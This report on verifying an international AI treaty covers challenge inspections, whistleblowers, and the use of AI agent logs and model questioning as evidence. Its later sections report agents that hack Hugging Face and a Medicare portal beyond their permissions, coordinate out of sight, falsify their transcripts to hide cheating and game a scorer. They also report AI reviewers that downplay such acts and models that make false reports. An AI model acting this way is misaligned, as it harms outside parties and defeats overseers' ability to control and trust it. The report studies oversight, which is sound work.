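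A member that suspects another of cheating can also request a challenge inspection of any site on the other's territory. Wasil and colleagues write that the inspection can begin within 12 hours of notification and that the accused state cannot refuse it. However, that notice period ends when the team reaches the country, and the host then has up to 108 hours to let inspectors into the site, though they can watch the exits earlier. The host may also cover equipment, remove sensitive papers and log off computers. Chemical residues may survive these measures, but in an AI laboratory most of the evidence would be on the computers.

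No member of the Chemical Weapons Convention has ever requested a challenge inspection. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari (2026) say in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* that states tend not to use such rights when a great power protects the suspected violator. They base their article on a database of 33 arms control treaties but do not discuss particular cases. Some suspected violators are great powers themselves. After the nerve agent attack in Salisbury in 2018, Britain accused Russia of having a secret chemical weapons programme but did not request a challenge inspection.

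An accuser also risks being wrong. In 1993, before the convention took effect, the United States claimed that the Chinese ship *Yinhe* was carrying chemical weapons ingredients to Iran. Inspectors searched the cargo and found none, which embarrassed the United States and angered China. Even a correct accusation can backfire if the accused state removes the evidence before inspectors arrive, because other governments may take a fruitless search as proof of innocence. The threat of an inspection may still have deterred some violations, but nobody can measure that effect when no state has used its right to request one.

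Andersson Sundén and colleagues suggest that unusual patterns of computer use should trigger AI inspections automatically, so that no state has to accuse another. This would work best for large data centres, where monitoring equipment could record such patterns, but would do little to find small, unmonitored clusters.

### Challenge inspections, warrants and interviews for AI

*Article X* of the draft AI treaty allows challenge inspections when a member requests one or the treaty organisation's own analysts find something suspicious. The host must grant access within 24 hours. In the meantime, officials may watch the site and search people and vehicles that leave. The organisation chooses inspectors from lists prepared in advance, and both the accused state and the state requesting the inspection must approve them. No country has to accept more than 20 inspections a year unless the organisation's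 Executive Council raises the limit.

A majority of the council must approve each inspection, so an accused state with powerful friends has a better chance of stopping one than under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Under that convention, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council, or 31 of its 41 members, vote to block it. On an AI council of the same size, 21 members could block an inspection by voting against it or abstaining. The United States and China would both have allies they could ask to do so.

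With search warrants, inspectors could find evidence that a visit to one site would miss. Scher proposes international warrants for buildings, files and computers, perhaps approved by a judge whom the host country had agreed to appoint. Researchers usually record their ideas and experiments, so a search may uncover notes even if nobody talks. But inspectors would need the local police to let them in, or at least not to stop them, so a warrant would be more useful against a company breaking its government's rules than against a secret government project.

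Scher suggests that a researcher's own country might oversee the interview to prevent misconduct by the interviewers. Experience in Iraq suggests that this would make the researcher much less likely to disclose a violation by that country.

Baker and colleagues outline a whistleblower programme that would keep the host in the room without letting it see the answers. An employee would read her laboratory's declarations on a computer while representatives of the laboratory and the verifier were present but unable to see the screen. She could then tell the verifier privately whether the declarations were true. The verifier would take only a hash (a short code calculated from the files) from the computer, to check that the laboratory had made the same declarations elsewhere. Both sides would agree beforehand on what the verifier could ask, and the laboratory could question its employees later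 to learn whether interviewers had pressed them for trade secrets.

Similar limits on questions would apply to ordinary interviews. These limits should make interviews more acceptable to companies, but inspectors in Iraq benefited from being able to follow up on unexpected answers. A reasonable compromise would be to set the subjects in advance and let interviewers choose their follow-up questions within them.

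Inspectors would also need enough expertise to understand the answers. According to Andersson Sundén and colleagues, inspectors at the IAEA and the chemical weapons organisation earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers in frontier AI may earn $500,000 to $3 million.

### Lie detection

The CIA and the National Security Agency require all their personnel to take polygraph tests. But Scher notes, citing a 2003 review by the US National Research Council, that scientists have not established whether polygraphs are reliable for screening. Unlike Baker and colleagues, he would still fund research into lie detection, because even a weak signal could prompt further investigation.

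Suppose a test catches 80 per cent of liars and wrongly flags 15 per cent of honest people. If ten honest employees took it, there would be an 80 per cent chance that at least one failed. Inspectors who treated a single failed test as proof of a violation would accuse most innocent laboratories. Even a perfect lie detector would miss violations that the staff did not know about, which is a likely problem when AI agents do most of the research.

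### Inspecting an automated laboratory

Consider a laboratory with ten employees and a declared cluster of 256 H100-equivalents. It says that it trains models to read medical scans, a permitted use. AI agents do nearly all the engineering, and the company encrypts its model weights, as any firm worried about theft might. A foreign intelligence agency suspects that the agents are also developing better ways to train general-purpose models, which the treaty forbids. The council approves a challenge inspection. (All the numbers in this example are invented.)

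The inspectors first count the chips, and the number matches the declaration. They ask the laboratory to keep all its records and leave the machines running. They then interview the ten employees separately on the same day: the director, four researchers and engineers, two technicians, a data manager, a finance manager and a security officer.

The engineers say they gave the agents a goal, let them run several hundred experiments, and then read a summary of the results. They may really not know which methods the agents tried, whether any were new, or what the finished model can do besides read scans. The technicians know about power supplies and broken chips but not about the programs. Even OpenAI learned only on 20 July 2026 that its agents had probably attacked the AI website Hugging Face a week earlier.

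In a conventional laboratory, inspectors could become suspicious of an engineer who couldn't explain her own work. Baker and colleagues suggest catching impostors by testing whether interviewees have the knowledge their jobs require. But in a laboratory where AI systems do the research, a genuine engineer might fail such a test. Inspectors could hear honest and consistent answers in ten interviews and still learn nothing about the experiments.

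The inspectors next compare the computing capacity with the declared work. In 30 days, 256 chips provide 184,320 chip-hours. If the records accounted for only 100,000, the director would have to explain the rest. But even if the records match the total to within 10 per cent, the limit of the inspectors' precision, about 18,400 chip-hours remain uncertain. A side project using 16 chips full-time would need only 11,520. Barnett found that many past innovations required less hardware than that.

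To learn more, the inspectors need access to the files.

| Evidence | What inspectors could learn | What the host would have to provide | What would stay uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model files | Whether each model matches a declared one | Decryption keys and a secure computer on site | How the laboratory made the model, and whether copies exist elsewhere |
| Capability tests | Whether a model has unexplained abilities | Permission to run current and earlier versions | Whether it is hiding abilities, and how much improvement is normal |
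| Training code | Whether training used methods unknown before the treaty | The full code and evidence that the cluster ran it | Whether the laboratory developed other methods for use elsewhere |

Without a key, the inspectors can see roughly how large an encrypted file is, but not what it contains. Size can still be a useful clue. A model that reads scans might take up a few gigabytes, so a one-terabyte file would need explaining.

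Capability tests could reveal the results of secret research. If an agreement froze compute and methods, models should stop improving, so Scher would treat an unexpected gain as a sign of a violation. He cautions that nobody can reliably predict a model's capabilities from the resources used to make it, and that models can increasingly detect when they are being tested. A surprising score would therefore justify further investigation but would not prove a breach. In this laboratory, a supposed scan reader that also excelled at designing training experiments would be highly suspicious even without a precise forecast.

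Reviewing training code would address the suspected violation more directly. Scher proposes such reviews as a routine check on large monitored clusters, to stop a covert project from developing a method on a few hidden chips and then using it on a cluster with more compute. During a short inspection, the team would probably depend on the automated code screening he favours for declared organisations, because the agents might have written more code in a month than people could read in a week. Both governments would have to trust the screening software. Inspectors would also need to confirm that the laboratory had handed over the code it actually ran, and repeating part of a training run could help them do so.

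The director may refuse to provide the keys. Suppose the inspectors thought before the visit that there was a 30 per cent chance of a violation, and that 90 per cent of guilty laboratories would refuse, while 60 per cent of innocent ones would too, for fear of theft. A refusal would then raise the estimate only to 39 per cent. If the treaty required access and protected the files well enough that only 5 per cent of innocent laboratories refused, a refusal would raise it to about 89 per cent. Baker and colleagues note that an agreement could also treat non-cooperation as a violation in itself, so inspectors would not have to prove what the files contained.

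### Questions that people could still answer

The employees know more about the company than about its experiments. The finance manager should know who paid for 256 chips, and inspectors can compare her answer with the seller's records. If the company claims to have customers, hospitals can confirm whether they use its product. The director should be able to explain why reading scans takes so much computing power and who chose the agents' goals. If the director says the ministry of health ordered the work but the finance manager says the ministry of defence paid for it, inspectors can pursue the contradiction without understanding the code.

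The laboratory's security officer should know who holds the encryption keys, who can connect to the cluster from outside and who receives the results. If one of these people has no role in medical imaging, the inspectors can interview that person too. Baker and colleagues list officials, cluster managers, suppliers, and finance and legal staff among those who might know of an undeclared project or data centre, and many of these people would have no reason to understand AI research.

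Questions about orders may be the hardest to answer from files. The Iraq Survey Group (ISG) found that Saddam's government had no written plan to revive its banned weapons after sanctions ended. His lieutenants understood that he wanted to revive them from their long association with him and from his occasional spoken remarks. Interviews with former officials were critical to that finding, but the ISG held them after the government had fallen.

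In the automated laboratory, perhaps only the director and one researcher know of an instruction from the government. They could easily agree on a story and would have strong reasons to keep to it. Inspectors would do better to check their account with people outside the laboratory, such as the official who approved the budget. An interview right limited to facility staff, like the one in the chemical convention, would not cover that official. Scher would include relevant officials as well as researchers, though governments would probably resist letting foreign inspectors question ministry officials even more than they would resist laboratory visits.

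## Human whistleblowers in an automated laboratory

Inspectors can question only the people they have found, and only about violations they have thought of. A whistleblower who comes forward may reveal a building, a budget or an order that no inspector had suspected. How much this helps a treaty depends on whom the whistleblower tells.

### Whom the employee tells

An employee who discovers forbidden research can report it inside the organisation, as many whistleblowers do first. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, pays people for information about fraud. About 75 per cent of those it rewarded in 2021 had first raised the matter internally, according to the AI Whistleblower Initiative's *INSIDE AI #16* (2025). An internal report can work if senior managers don't know about the violation, but if they ordered it, the report only identifies the employee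 to them.

The employee can also go to her own government, which may well act against a company that is breaking national law, though the government may already be involved. The AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* considers a company that secretly builds artificial general intelligence, meaning AI at least as good as the best people at every cognitive task. If the president first heard of the project from a whistleblower, he might shut it down, so the company would brief him early and ask for help keeping the technology from China. When somebody later spoke out, his first thought would be "Traitor!", and the White House could help discredit the report. This is a prediction about American politics, but the reasoning is even stronger for a project the government itself started.

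National law gives the least protection to the employees a treaty partner most needs, those who will report their own government to a foreign state or an international verifier. An American who gives defence secrets to a foreign government can face life imprisonment or the death penalty. China's criminal law also allows life imprisonment for passing state secrets abroad. Neither country makes an exception for secrets that reveal a treaty violation.

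A government can also change the law after a whistleblower has spoken. In 1992 the chemist Vil Mirzayanov told the Russian press that his country was still developing nerve agents while it negotiated a ban on chemical weapons. Prime Minister Viktor Chernomyrdin then signed a secret decree that made the disclosure a crime retroactively. Prosecutors dropped the case in 1994, after Mirzayanov had spent time in prison.

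### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned the development and production of biological weapons, but gave nobody the power to inspect. Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024), in *Governing dual-use technologies*, cite it as a warning for AI agreements, because the Soviet Union violated it in secret until defectors exposed its weapons programme.

The Soviet Union had worked on such weapons since the 1920s. Around the time it signed the convention, it began a larger programme that used genetic engineering, and it hid much of the work in a nominally civilian organisation called Biopreparat. Davis (1999), in *Nuclear blindness*, estimates that Biopreparat employed at least 50,000 people at its height, with another 15,000 at military institutes. Civilian research never made up much more than 15 per cent of the activity at any of Biopreparat's 52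 sites. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat previously known as Kanatjan Alibekov, gave the US Congress a lower figure in *Testimony of Dr. Kenneth Alibek* (1999). He said that he had been responsible for about 32,000 employees and that Biopreparat had more than half of the programme's staff. That implies a total below 64,000, compared with at least 65,000 in Davis's estimate.

Western governments had suspicions about Soviet compliance. The CIA blamed a 1979 anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk on weapons research, and the Kremlin denied it (The Spectator, 1993). Davis, who served in British defence intelligence from 1987, recalled in Frontline's *Dr. Christopher Davis* that people were already seriously worried, but that others played down the concern. Tucker writes in Issues in Science and Technology that the full size of the programme became known only through the defections of senior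 scientists in 1989 and 1992.

Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected first. While visiting France in 1989, he asked for asylum at the British embassy in Paris. In January 1991 British and American experts made the first foreign visit to Biopreparat's sites, which both sides kept secret. Alibek followed in 1992. In *Biohazard*, he says that he fled with his family after seventeen years in the organisation and gave American officials their first comprehensive picture of its work. According to Davis, the United States and Britain were then sure enough that the programme was continuing that they openly challenged Russia about it as late as 1993. These two very senior defectors could show that a violation had happened but not that it had ended, and when Davis wrote in 1999, Western experts had still not been able to visit the military institutes.

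If 65,000 people had worked on the programme for all 17 years between the signing of the convention and Pasechnik's defection, the rate would have been one senior defector per 1.1 million person-years, well below Grimes's lowest estimate. However, most of the staff were not supposed to know what they were working on. At Vector, a virus institute in Siberia with about 4,200 employees, about 30 were cleared to know that the work was for offensive weapons. The rest were told that it was civilian research or, if they knew a little more, defence against a biological attack. Igor Domaradsky, a senior scientist in the programme, thought only a child could have believed this, so the cover story may have worked mainly by giving people an excuse not to ask.

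Officials also gave the staff a reason not to object. They told scientists at the military institutes about the convention but said that the United States was violating it and that they therefore had a duty to defend their country. Biopreparat scientists later claimed that nobody had told them about the convention.

Secrecy also limited what a defector could reveal. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, explains that even Biopreparat's managers lacked the clearance to know about top-level decisions, including how the armed forces meant to use the weapons. They learned some of this from military scientists, who let it slip while working with them or relaxing afterwards. A laboratory whose researchers are mostly AI agents would have far fewer such conversations.

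Defectors who describe their own work accurately can still be wrong about what they inferred. The Los Angeles Times' *Selling the threat of bioterrorism* reports that Alibek concluded Soviet forces had used tularemia, an infectious disease, against German troops in the Second World War. Specialists on the programme have rejected that claim. It concerned events before he was born, so it has little bearing on his account of the institutes he ran, but a government could have used it to discredit him.

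### The price Mordechai Vanunu paid

Mordechai Vanunu was a technician at Dimona, Israel's nuclear centre in the Negev desert, until 1985. He secretly took about 60 photographs there and in 1986 offered his story to the *Sunday Times* in London. The newspaper spent weeks checking it with nuclear scientists. Meanwhile a rival paper, the *Sunday Mirror*, printed one of his photographs with an article suggesting he was a fraud.

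Vanunu had disappeared by the time the *Sunday Times* published on 5 October. An Israeli intelligence agent had persuaded him to go to Rome with her, where her colleagues drugged him and took him to Israel by ship. A court convicted him of treason and espionage after a closed trial. He served 18 years, more than 11 of them in solitary confinement. After his release in 2004, Israel barred him from leaving the country and restricted his contact with foreigners.

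Israel had not joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, so Vanunu did not reveal a breach of it. But his case shows how dangerous the weeks between making a disclosure and being believed can be. The British government put Pasechnik in a safe house as soon as it had confirmed who he was, and questioned him there. A treaty verifier would also have to protect people before it knew whether their claims were true, and accept the expense of protecting some whose claims turned out to be false.

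### Rewards, asylum and private visits

The SEC pays whistleblowers between 10 and 30 per cent of the penalties it collects with their help. Baker and colleagues cite awards of about $600 million in 2023, which implies at least $2 billion in penalties. A treaty could not copy this formula, because a government running a covert project will not pay a fine that the verifier could use to fund a reward. The parties would need to set up a fund and fix the rewards in advance.

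The rewards would have to be large. A researcher who earns $1 million a year and expects to work for another 20 years would lose $20 million if speaking out ended her career. To discourage false accusations, Baker and colleagues suggest paying only when the verifier can confirm a report independently. If the researcher thinks there is a 50 per cent chance of confirmation, she would need a reward of $40 million to match her expected earnings, before allowing for any danger to her family. The parties could easily afford a few such payments, since a single large AI data centre costs billions.

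The draft AI treaty offers whistleblowers protection but sets no payment. *Article X* covers employees, contractors, officials, suppliers and researchers who in good faith give credible information about a violation, as well as relatives and close associates at risk because of it. Governments would have to prevent dismissal, threats, prosecution, imprisonment and limits on movement, and mistreating a whistleblower would violate the treaty. Non-disclosure agreements would not apply to these reports. Governments would also have to offer whistleblowers and their families asylum, travel documents and safe transit.

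Under the draft, a person may report either to the treaty organisation or to any member state. An American could therefore lawfully tell the Chinese government about a secret American project, and a Chinese researcher could tell the American government about a Chinese one. Both governments would have to change their espionage laws to allow this. They would probably be more willing to accept reports to an international body that keeps the source's name from the other side. A government already breaking the treaty might also ignore its protections for whistleblowers, but that would be a second violation, which might be easier to prove than the first.

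Asylum helps only people who can get out. For the rest, Baker and colleagues propose holding regular in-person meetings in a nearby office that the verifier has secured. The inspected party would have to send relevant employees, and everyone would stay for the same length of time so that a long conversation would not expose a whistleblower. Sending every employee would be impractical at the largest suppliers (the chip maker TSMC and Amazon's cloud business each have around 100,000) but easy at a laboratory with a staff of 50.

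### AI whistleblower law in the United States and Europe

AI companies have sometimes used contracts to keep former staff quiet. Daniel Kokotajlo, who now leads the AI Futures Project, left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, even though this put his equity at risk. After the terms became public, OpenAI said it would not enforce them.

In May 2025 Senator Charles Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bipartisan bill that would address this kind of pressure. According to the AI Whistleblower Initiative, the bill would protect people who tell their employer or the US government about security vulnerabilities or specific threats to public safety. Someone who lost a job for doing so could get it back, with double back pay. This would help an employee worried about losing her salary, but would do little for one facing an espionage charge.

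California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, bars developers of frontier models from punishing employees who report catastrophic risks, defined as risks of more than 50 deaths or injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The law protects only employees whose job involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report to managers, the state's attorney general or the federal government. An engineer without such a role who notices a forbidden experiment may not be protected, and the law does not cover anyone's reports to a foreign verifier.

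In the European Union, the 2019 whistleblower directive has applied to violations of the AI Act since August 2026. It covers contractors and former employees as well as current employees. They can report to the European Commission's AI Office, which opened a channel for anonymous reports in November 2025. A French engineer can therefore report her employer to a body that the French government does not control, which is the closest existing equivalent to telling an international verifier. However, the AI Act does not apply to systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, and a covert government project would probably claim that exemption.

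### Six conditions for a useful disclosure

For a disclosure to help a verifier, someone must see the violation, understand it, object to it, have proof, reach a channel and be believed. Automation reduces the number of people in the laboratory, but it makes some of these steps more likely for each person who remains.

In a conventional company, many people see work that is not their own. Calvin French-Owen, who left OpenAI in 2025, recalled that nearly everything there ran on the messaging service Slack and that several teams had built competing prototypes of the same product. If AI agents do the work, employees have fewer chances to come across it. The AI Futures Project expects that only a few dozen people would be responsible for checking whether a secretly built system was safe. But those few might see more than anyone at Biopreparat did, because AI agents can summarise every experiment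 and answer questions about it, unless the project's leaders restrict their access.

Staff who see an experiment may not recognise it as a violation. The same training code might serve a permitted medical model or a forbidden general one, and a manager can say that the verifier has approved it. Baker and colleagues suggest training employees in the rules and testing their knowledge, which would at least make this excuse harder to use. A good summary might also explain an experiment's purpose more plainly than the code does. But if the agents describe their work using a cover story, the staff may never learn the real purpose.

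A government can choose people who are unlikely to object and tell them, as Soviet officials did, that the other side is cheating too. With only 20 people to persuade, it can give each one more attention and money. But each would also find it hard to think of herself as a minor participant, and some may fear the technology itself. A Soviet biologist could imagine that the weapons would threaten only foreigners, while a researcher who thinks an AI system may escape control has reason to fear for her own family.

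Evidence should be easier to take out of an automated laboratory. One page listing an experiment's purpose, date and cluster could direct inspectors to the right machines, and an employee could photograph it on a screen without leaving a record of a copied file, whereas Vanunu needed about 60 photographs. But AI systems also make such a page easy to forge, so the verifier would have to compare it with something a forger could not know, such as the cluster's power use at the time. Treaty rules could also be an obstacle, because Baker and colleagues would not let employees take models, data or code out of protected systems. An exception for short records of an experiment would help.

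Members of a small team would probably find it harder to reach a reporting channel. Security officers can follow 20 people everywhere and question all of them after any suspicious meeting. Pasechnik could defect because the Soviet authorities let him visit France, and a government that needed only 20 people could stop all of them from traveling abroad.

Finally, the verifier must believe the report, but a truthful account of a very advanced project may sound like hype. The AI Futures Project guesses that companies already announce new capabilities three to nine months after they first have them, so even an accurate report may describe something outsiders have never seen. A small project also has fewer people who could corroborate a report. Alibek could confirm and add to what Pasechnik had said because the programme was so large that two senior people left it independently.

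Technical evidence can sometimes replace a second witness. In July 2025 someone claiming to work for Huawei anonymously alleged that a team there had taken the weights of competitors' models and presented them as its own. According to the AI Whistleblower Initiative, a group called HonestAGI had found a correlation of 0.927 between the parameters of a Huawei model and one of Alibaba's, when comparisons between similar models usually stay below 0.7. Huawei denied building its model by further training another company's, but acknowledged using some open-source code. The analysis gave outsiders a reason to take an unnamed person seriously, though it didn't prove the allegation. The comparison was possible because both companies had released their models' weights, which a covert project would not do.

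The table combines the six conditions for a conventional project with 300 people and an automated one with 20. All the numbers are invented. Each percentage is the share of people who meet a condition, among those who meet all the conditions above it.

| Condition | Conventional, 300 people | Automated, 20 people |
|---|---|---|
| Sees the violation | 30% | 90% |
| Understands it | 50% | 90% |
| Objects to it | 10% | 5% |
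| Has proof | 30% | 60% |
| Reaches a channel | 30% | 20% |
| Is believed | 50% | 50% |
| Meets all six | 0.07% | 0.24% |
| Chance of at least one useful disclosure | 18% | 5% |

In this example, each member of the automated project is 3.6 times as likely to make a useful disclosure, but the project has one-fifteenth as many people, so the overall chance of a useful disclosure falls from 18 to 5 per cent. The calculation again treats people's decisions as independent, so it overstates the chance, most of all for the larger project.

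Because the percentages multiply, quadrupling any one of them for the automated project would have the same effect. A treaty can do little about whom a government recruits, but it can give people a safe way to talk. If regular private visits raised the share who reach a channel from 20 to 80 per cent, the chance of a useful disclosure would rise from 5 to about 18 per cent, matching the conventional project without visits.

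Private interviews with the verifier would work only for people on the verifier's list. A government could staff its project with unknown engineers, who would never have to attend, if it can find enough good ones. If it needs well-known researchers, it must either remove them from their official jobs, which others may notice, or leave them there and keep sending them to the interviews.

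## AI systems and their logs as sources of evidence

A project that replaces researchers with AI agents has fewer people who could talk to a verifier, but it can keep far more detailed records. An agent's commands, messages and chain of thought (the reasoning it writes before acting) are all text, and the project's operators can save all of it. Two incidents at OpenAI in the summer of 2026 showed how much investigators could learn from such records when the staff did not know what had happened.

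### Two incidents that the staff missed

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of the website Hugging Face without being told to. OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 describes how slowly the company found out. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, and the next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked whether its data was affected. On 19 July a monitoring tool raised an alert about unusual activity on OpenAI's internal systems. While investigating, staff found Hugging Face login credentials among files the agents had saved, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them because of the attack. After this confirmation, on 20 July, OpenAI concluded that its agents were probably responsible.

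If an inspector had asked OpenAI's managers about the attack on 15 July, they would have honestly denied it. But some employees had seen warning signs. In late May an internal team noticed an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June security staff traced suspicious activity to agents using such a board in another test, and the staff on call advised that the test could continue. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed some signs and failed to act on others. Interviews with those employees might have given an inspector a lead, but not an account of the attack, because nobody at the company knew about it.

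The records contained a much fuller account. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI reading them. They had access to more than 70,000 messages and files from the board and about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and reasoning. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had used the board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Most were trying to find out how the test was scored.

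The transcripts also included the agents' reasoning about the attack. One agent noted that the attack was outside the intended scope, then wrote: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." UN inspectors in Iraq seldom had such direct evidence of motives.

The other incident went unnoticed for longer. On 18 June, an OpenAI agent researching public medical spending gained unauthorised access to files on a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI discovered this in mid-August, when the Hugging Face attack led it to review earlier activity, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026). OpenAI told the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after the access, and said it had found no evidence that the agent saw patient records. The government's systems had also failed to detect the breach,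 and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said an investigation would examine why (Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026)).

OpenAI therefore held evidence of the Medicare access for about two months before anyone there recognised it, and for several more weeks before Australia heard about it. A treaty that only required laboratories to keep logs would leave a verifier, like Australia, dependent on the laboratory to notice the evidence and report it. The treaty would also need to give the verifier a right to read the logs.

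### Are the logs complete and genuine?

METR first received about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. After METR pointed out gaps, OpenAI ran a broader search for agents that had used the message board and supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of which METR already had. To estimate what was still missing, METR picked 100 messages from the board at random and looked for the transcript in which an agent had written each one. It concluded that it had a little over 90 per cent of the agents' activity on the board. Many transcripts lacked short stretches, partly because the agents' computing environments had been resetting themselves.

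The check worked because METR could compare two sets of records and OpenAI wanted it to succeed. OpenAI set the limits of the investigation, which covered 26 June to 13 July and excluded earlier message boards and a later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems. METR could ask for more data but could not search the company's computers. A government hiding forbidden research could hand over complete transcripts of its permitted work and leave out everything else. To notice the omission, inspectors would have to compare the transcripts with a total that the laboratory did not supply, such as the computing time recorded by their own sensors.

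At least 96 of the transcripts, about 7 per cent, were also partly false. They showed an agent running one command when it had run another, or showed a result that the command had not produced. The agents wrongly believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts, and they wanted to make cheating look legitimate. All the falsifications METR found were small and obvious experiments, but it could not rule out subtler ones. Agents had also gained administrator rights over the message board's server by 19 July, the day before OpenAI copied its contents. METR thought it unlikely that they had deleted or altered much.

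Here the agents had doctored the records without the management's knowledge, whereas in a conventional laboratory inspectors mainly have to worry about the management doing so. A dishonest government would still be more dangerous, since it controls the computers and could have an AI system forge thousands of plausible transcripts. One defence is for the laboratory to send the verifier a hash of each day's logs, which would expose later changes but not logs that were false from the start. To catch those, Baker and colleagues suggest using secured chips to check that declared work can be reproduced, and checking that the computation it needs adds up to the total measured by sensors.

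Records kept by someone else are harder to forge. Hugging Face had found one of OpenAI's server names in its own investigation before the two companies shared their findings, so the evidence linking them did not depend on OpenAI's logs alone.

### Letting software read the records

OpenAI let METR read the raw transcripts but limited it to publishing thirty excerpts from the agents' reasoning, and removed some figures to protect its intellectual property. METR says the unmarked redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions. It also admits that, while drafting, it considered the risk of discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in. Rival governments would trust each other much less than OpenAI and METR do. The transcripts of agents doing AI research would contain a laboratory's most valuable methods, and an American company would be very unlikely to show them to Chinese inspectors.

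Scher favours automated screening for declared organisations, which could keep those methods confidential, and he would extend it from code to experiment logs and research documents. He thinks inspectors would have difficulty confirming that every required review took place and finding a reviewer that was competent, hard to trick and not trying to sabotage the verification.

METR's investigation suggests that the unreliability of AI reviewers is a serious problem. The transcripts were far too long for the three investigators to read, so they gave most of the reading to agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. One reviewing agent overlooked a large amount of data, and another reported differences between two datasets that did not exist. The reviewers also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent they were reviewing. For example, one agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change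 to Hugging Face's code under a harmless description, and the reviewer did not clearly say that this was malicious or deceptive. When METR asked another agent to check the review, it suggested that the review might have made the behaviour sound too concerning, because other agents had approved it.

GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack, making up about 5 per cent of the agents involved. METR noticed no deliberate lies in the model's analysis but was not confident it would have detected them. Under a treaty, the two sides could each choose a reviewing model and compare the findings, so that no model would be the only judge of its own copies. Both models would have to run on a computer that neither side could secretly alter.

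Cost would limit how many transcripts inspectors could read. METR estimates that its transcript review used about $400,000 worth of computing credits, or roughly $300 per transcript. Suppose a laboratory runs 20,000 agents a week and inspectors review 100 transcripts at random. If 700 agents are doing forbidden work, the sample has a 97 per cent chance of including at least one of them. If only 20 are, the chance is about 10 per cent, and raising it to 96 per cent would take 3,000 transcripts and $900,000 a week. These figures assume that the reviewer recognises every violation it reads. Cheaper models would reduce the cost, but a small forbidden project inside a large permitted one would remain much harder to find than something on the scale of the Hugging Face attack.

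### Questioning a model

Inspectors might also try to interview the model. Unlike a human researcher, who remembers last month's experiments, a model normally keeps nothing from one session to the next unless someone saves it, so a fresh copy of the model that attacked Hugging Face would have no record of the attack. The agents had the same problem. As the agent that founded the message board neared the end of its run, it sent a file of its findings to a newer agent with the same task. Inspectors would learn more from that file than from questioning another copy of the model.

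Inspectors could give a copy of the model the old transcript and ask it to explain what it had done. The copy would interpret the transcript much as any other reader would, though it might understand the agents' cryptic shorthand better. It could not report events missing from the transcript unless, as with secret methods, it had been trained on the project's internal records.

METR could not question the model that ran about 95 per cent of the agents in the attack, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it afterwards. This was a sensible precaution with an internal research model that had helped break into another company, but it also removed a possible source of evidence. A treaty could require laboratories to preserve such models and let inspectors question them on an isolated computer.

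Every question an inspector asks reveals something about what the inspector knows, and a human witness can use this to adjust later answers. With a model, the inspector can avoid this problem by restarting the session and asking again in different words, as many times as necessary. To measure how often the model gives false answers, inspectors could also ask about things they already know.

Interviews with people are useful because inspectors can compare independent accounts, but questioning many copies of one AI model would not provide this independence. The copies share the same training, so if the owner has trained the model to deny a project, a thousand copies may all give the same denial without having to coordinate, and their agreement would prove very little. Inspectors would learn more by questioning a version from before the suspected violation began, if they could be sure it was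 genuine, and comparing its answers with those of the current model.

### Models that report violations

Developers could also train models to refuse forbidden research and report anyone who asked for it. Baker and colleagues call such models AI whistleblowers. If every copy behaved this way, replacing 500 researchers with agents would increase the number of potential informants.

The Hugging Face attack offers some evidence on whether models report wrongdoing to humans without special training. METR searched all its transcripts for agents that considered alerting a human to the hacking or cheating, and found between three and six genuine cases among about 1,300. None of those agents alerted a human. Some reasoned that reporting was not their task. Others reasoned that they had no way to report, and did not look for one. Some raised their concerns with the other agents on the message board.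 One agent recognised that another was uploading malicious data and decided to stay out of it, but did not tell a human either.

This was an accident rather than a controlled test, and the conditions did not favour reporting. The agents had no reporting channel, and OpenAI had trained the main model to be highly persistent and to work with other agents. Models have behaved differently in experiments that gave them a channel. In May 2025 Anthropic reported that its Claude Opus 4 model sometimes contacted the authorities or the press in tests where it had access to email, was instructed to act boldly, and came across serious wrongdoing by its users. Whether a model reports wrongdoing therefore seems to depend heavily on its instructions and tools, which the owner normally controls.

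False reports would be a serious problem. In October 2025 Anthropic published results from Petri, a tool that places models in invented situations and has another model examine their behaviour. Some models tried to report companies for conduct that the scenario made plainly harmless, such as putting sugar in sweets. If a laboratory ran 20,000 agents a week and even one in a thousand made a false report, inspectors would receive 20 false reports a week from that laboratory alone. Reports of the same event from several agents might not make it more credible, since copies of a model are likely to share a misunderstanding. An outsider could also provoke a false alarm by planting misleading documents where the agents would read them.

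Inspectors could measure a model's error rate in advance by staging violations and harmless activities for thousands of its copies. They could never test a human whistleblower so thoroughly. But a model that recognised the test might behave differently when facing a real violation.

The owner of the weights could also remove the reporting behaviour. Retraining a model to stop refusing certain requests usually takes far less computation than the original training, and it would be simpler still to block the model's messages. Inspectors at a declared laboratory could check that the approved version was running and that its reporting channel worked. But a government with a covert project would use a version that did not report, and that version, unlike a researcher, could not have a change of heart and reveal the project.

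Governments would have their own objection to the channel, because an agent that could report to foreign inspectors could also send them secrets. They would probably insist on short messages in a fixed format, containing, for example, the time and location of a suspected violation. That might be enough for inspectors to know which logs to read.

### Monitoring AI systems instead of people

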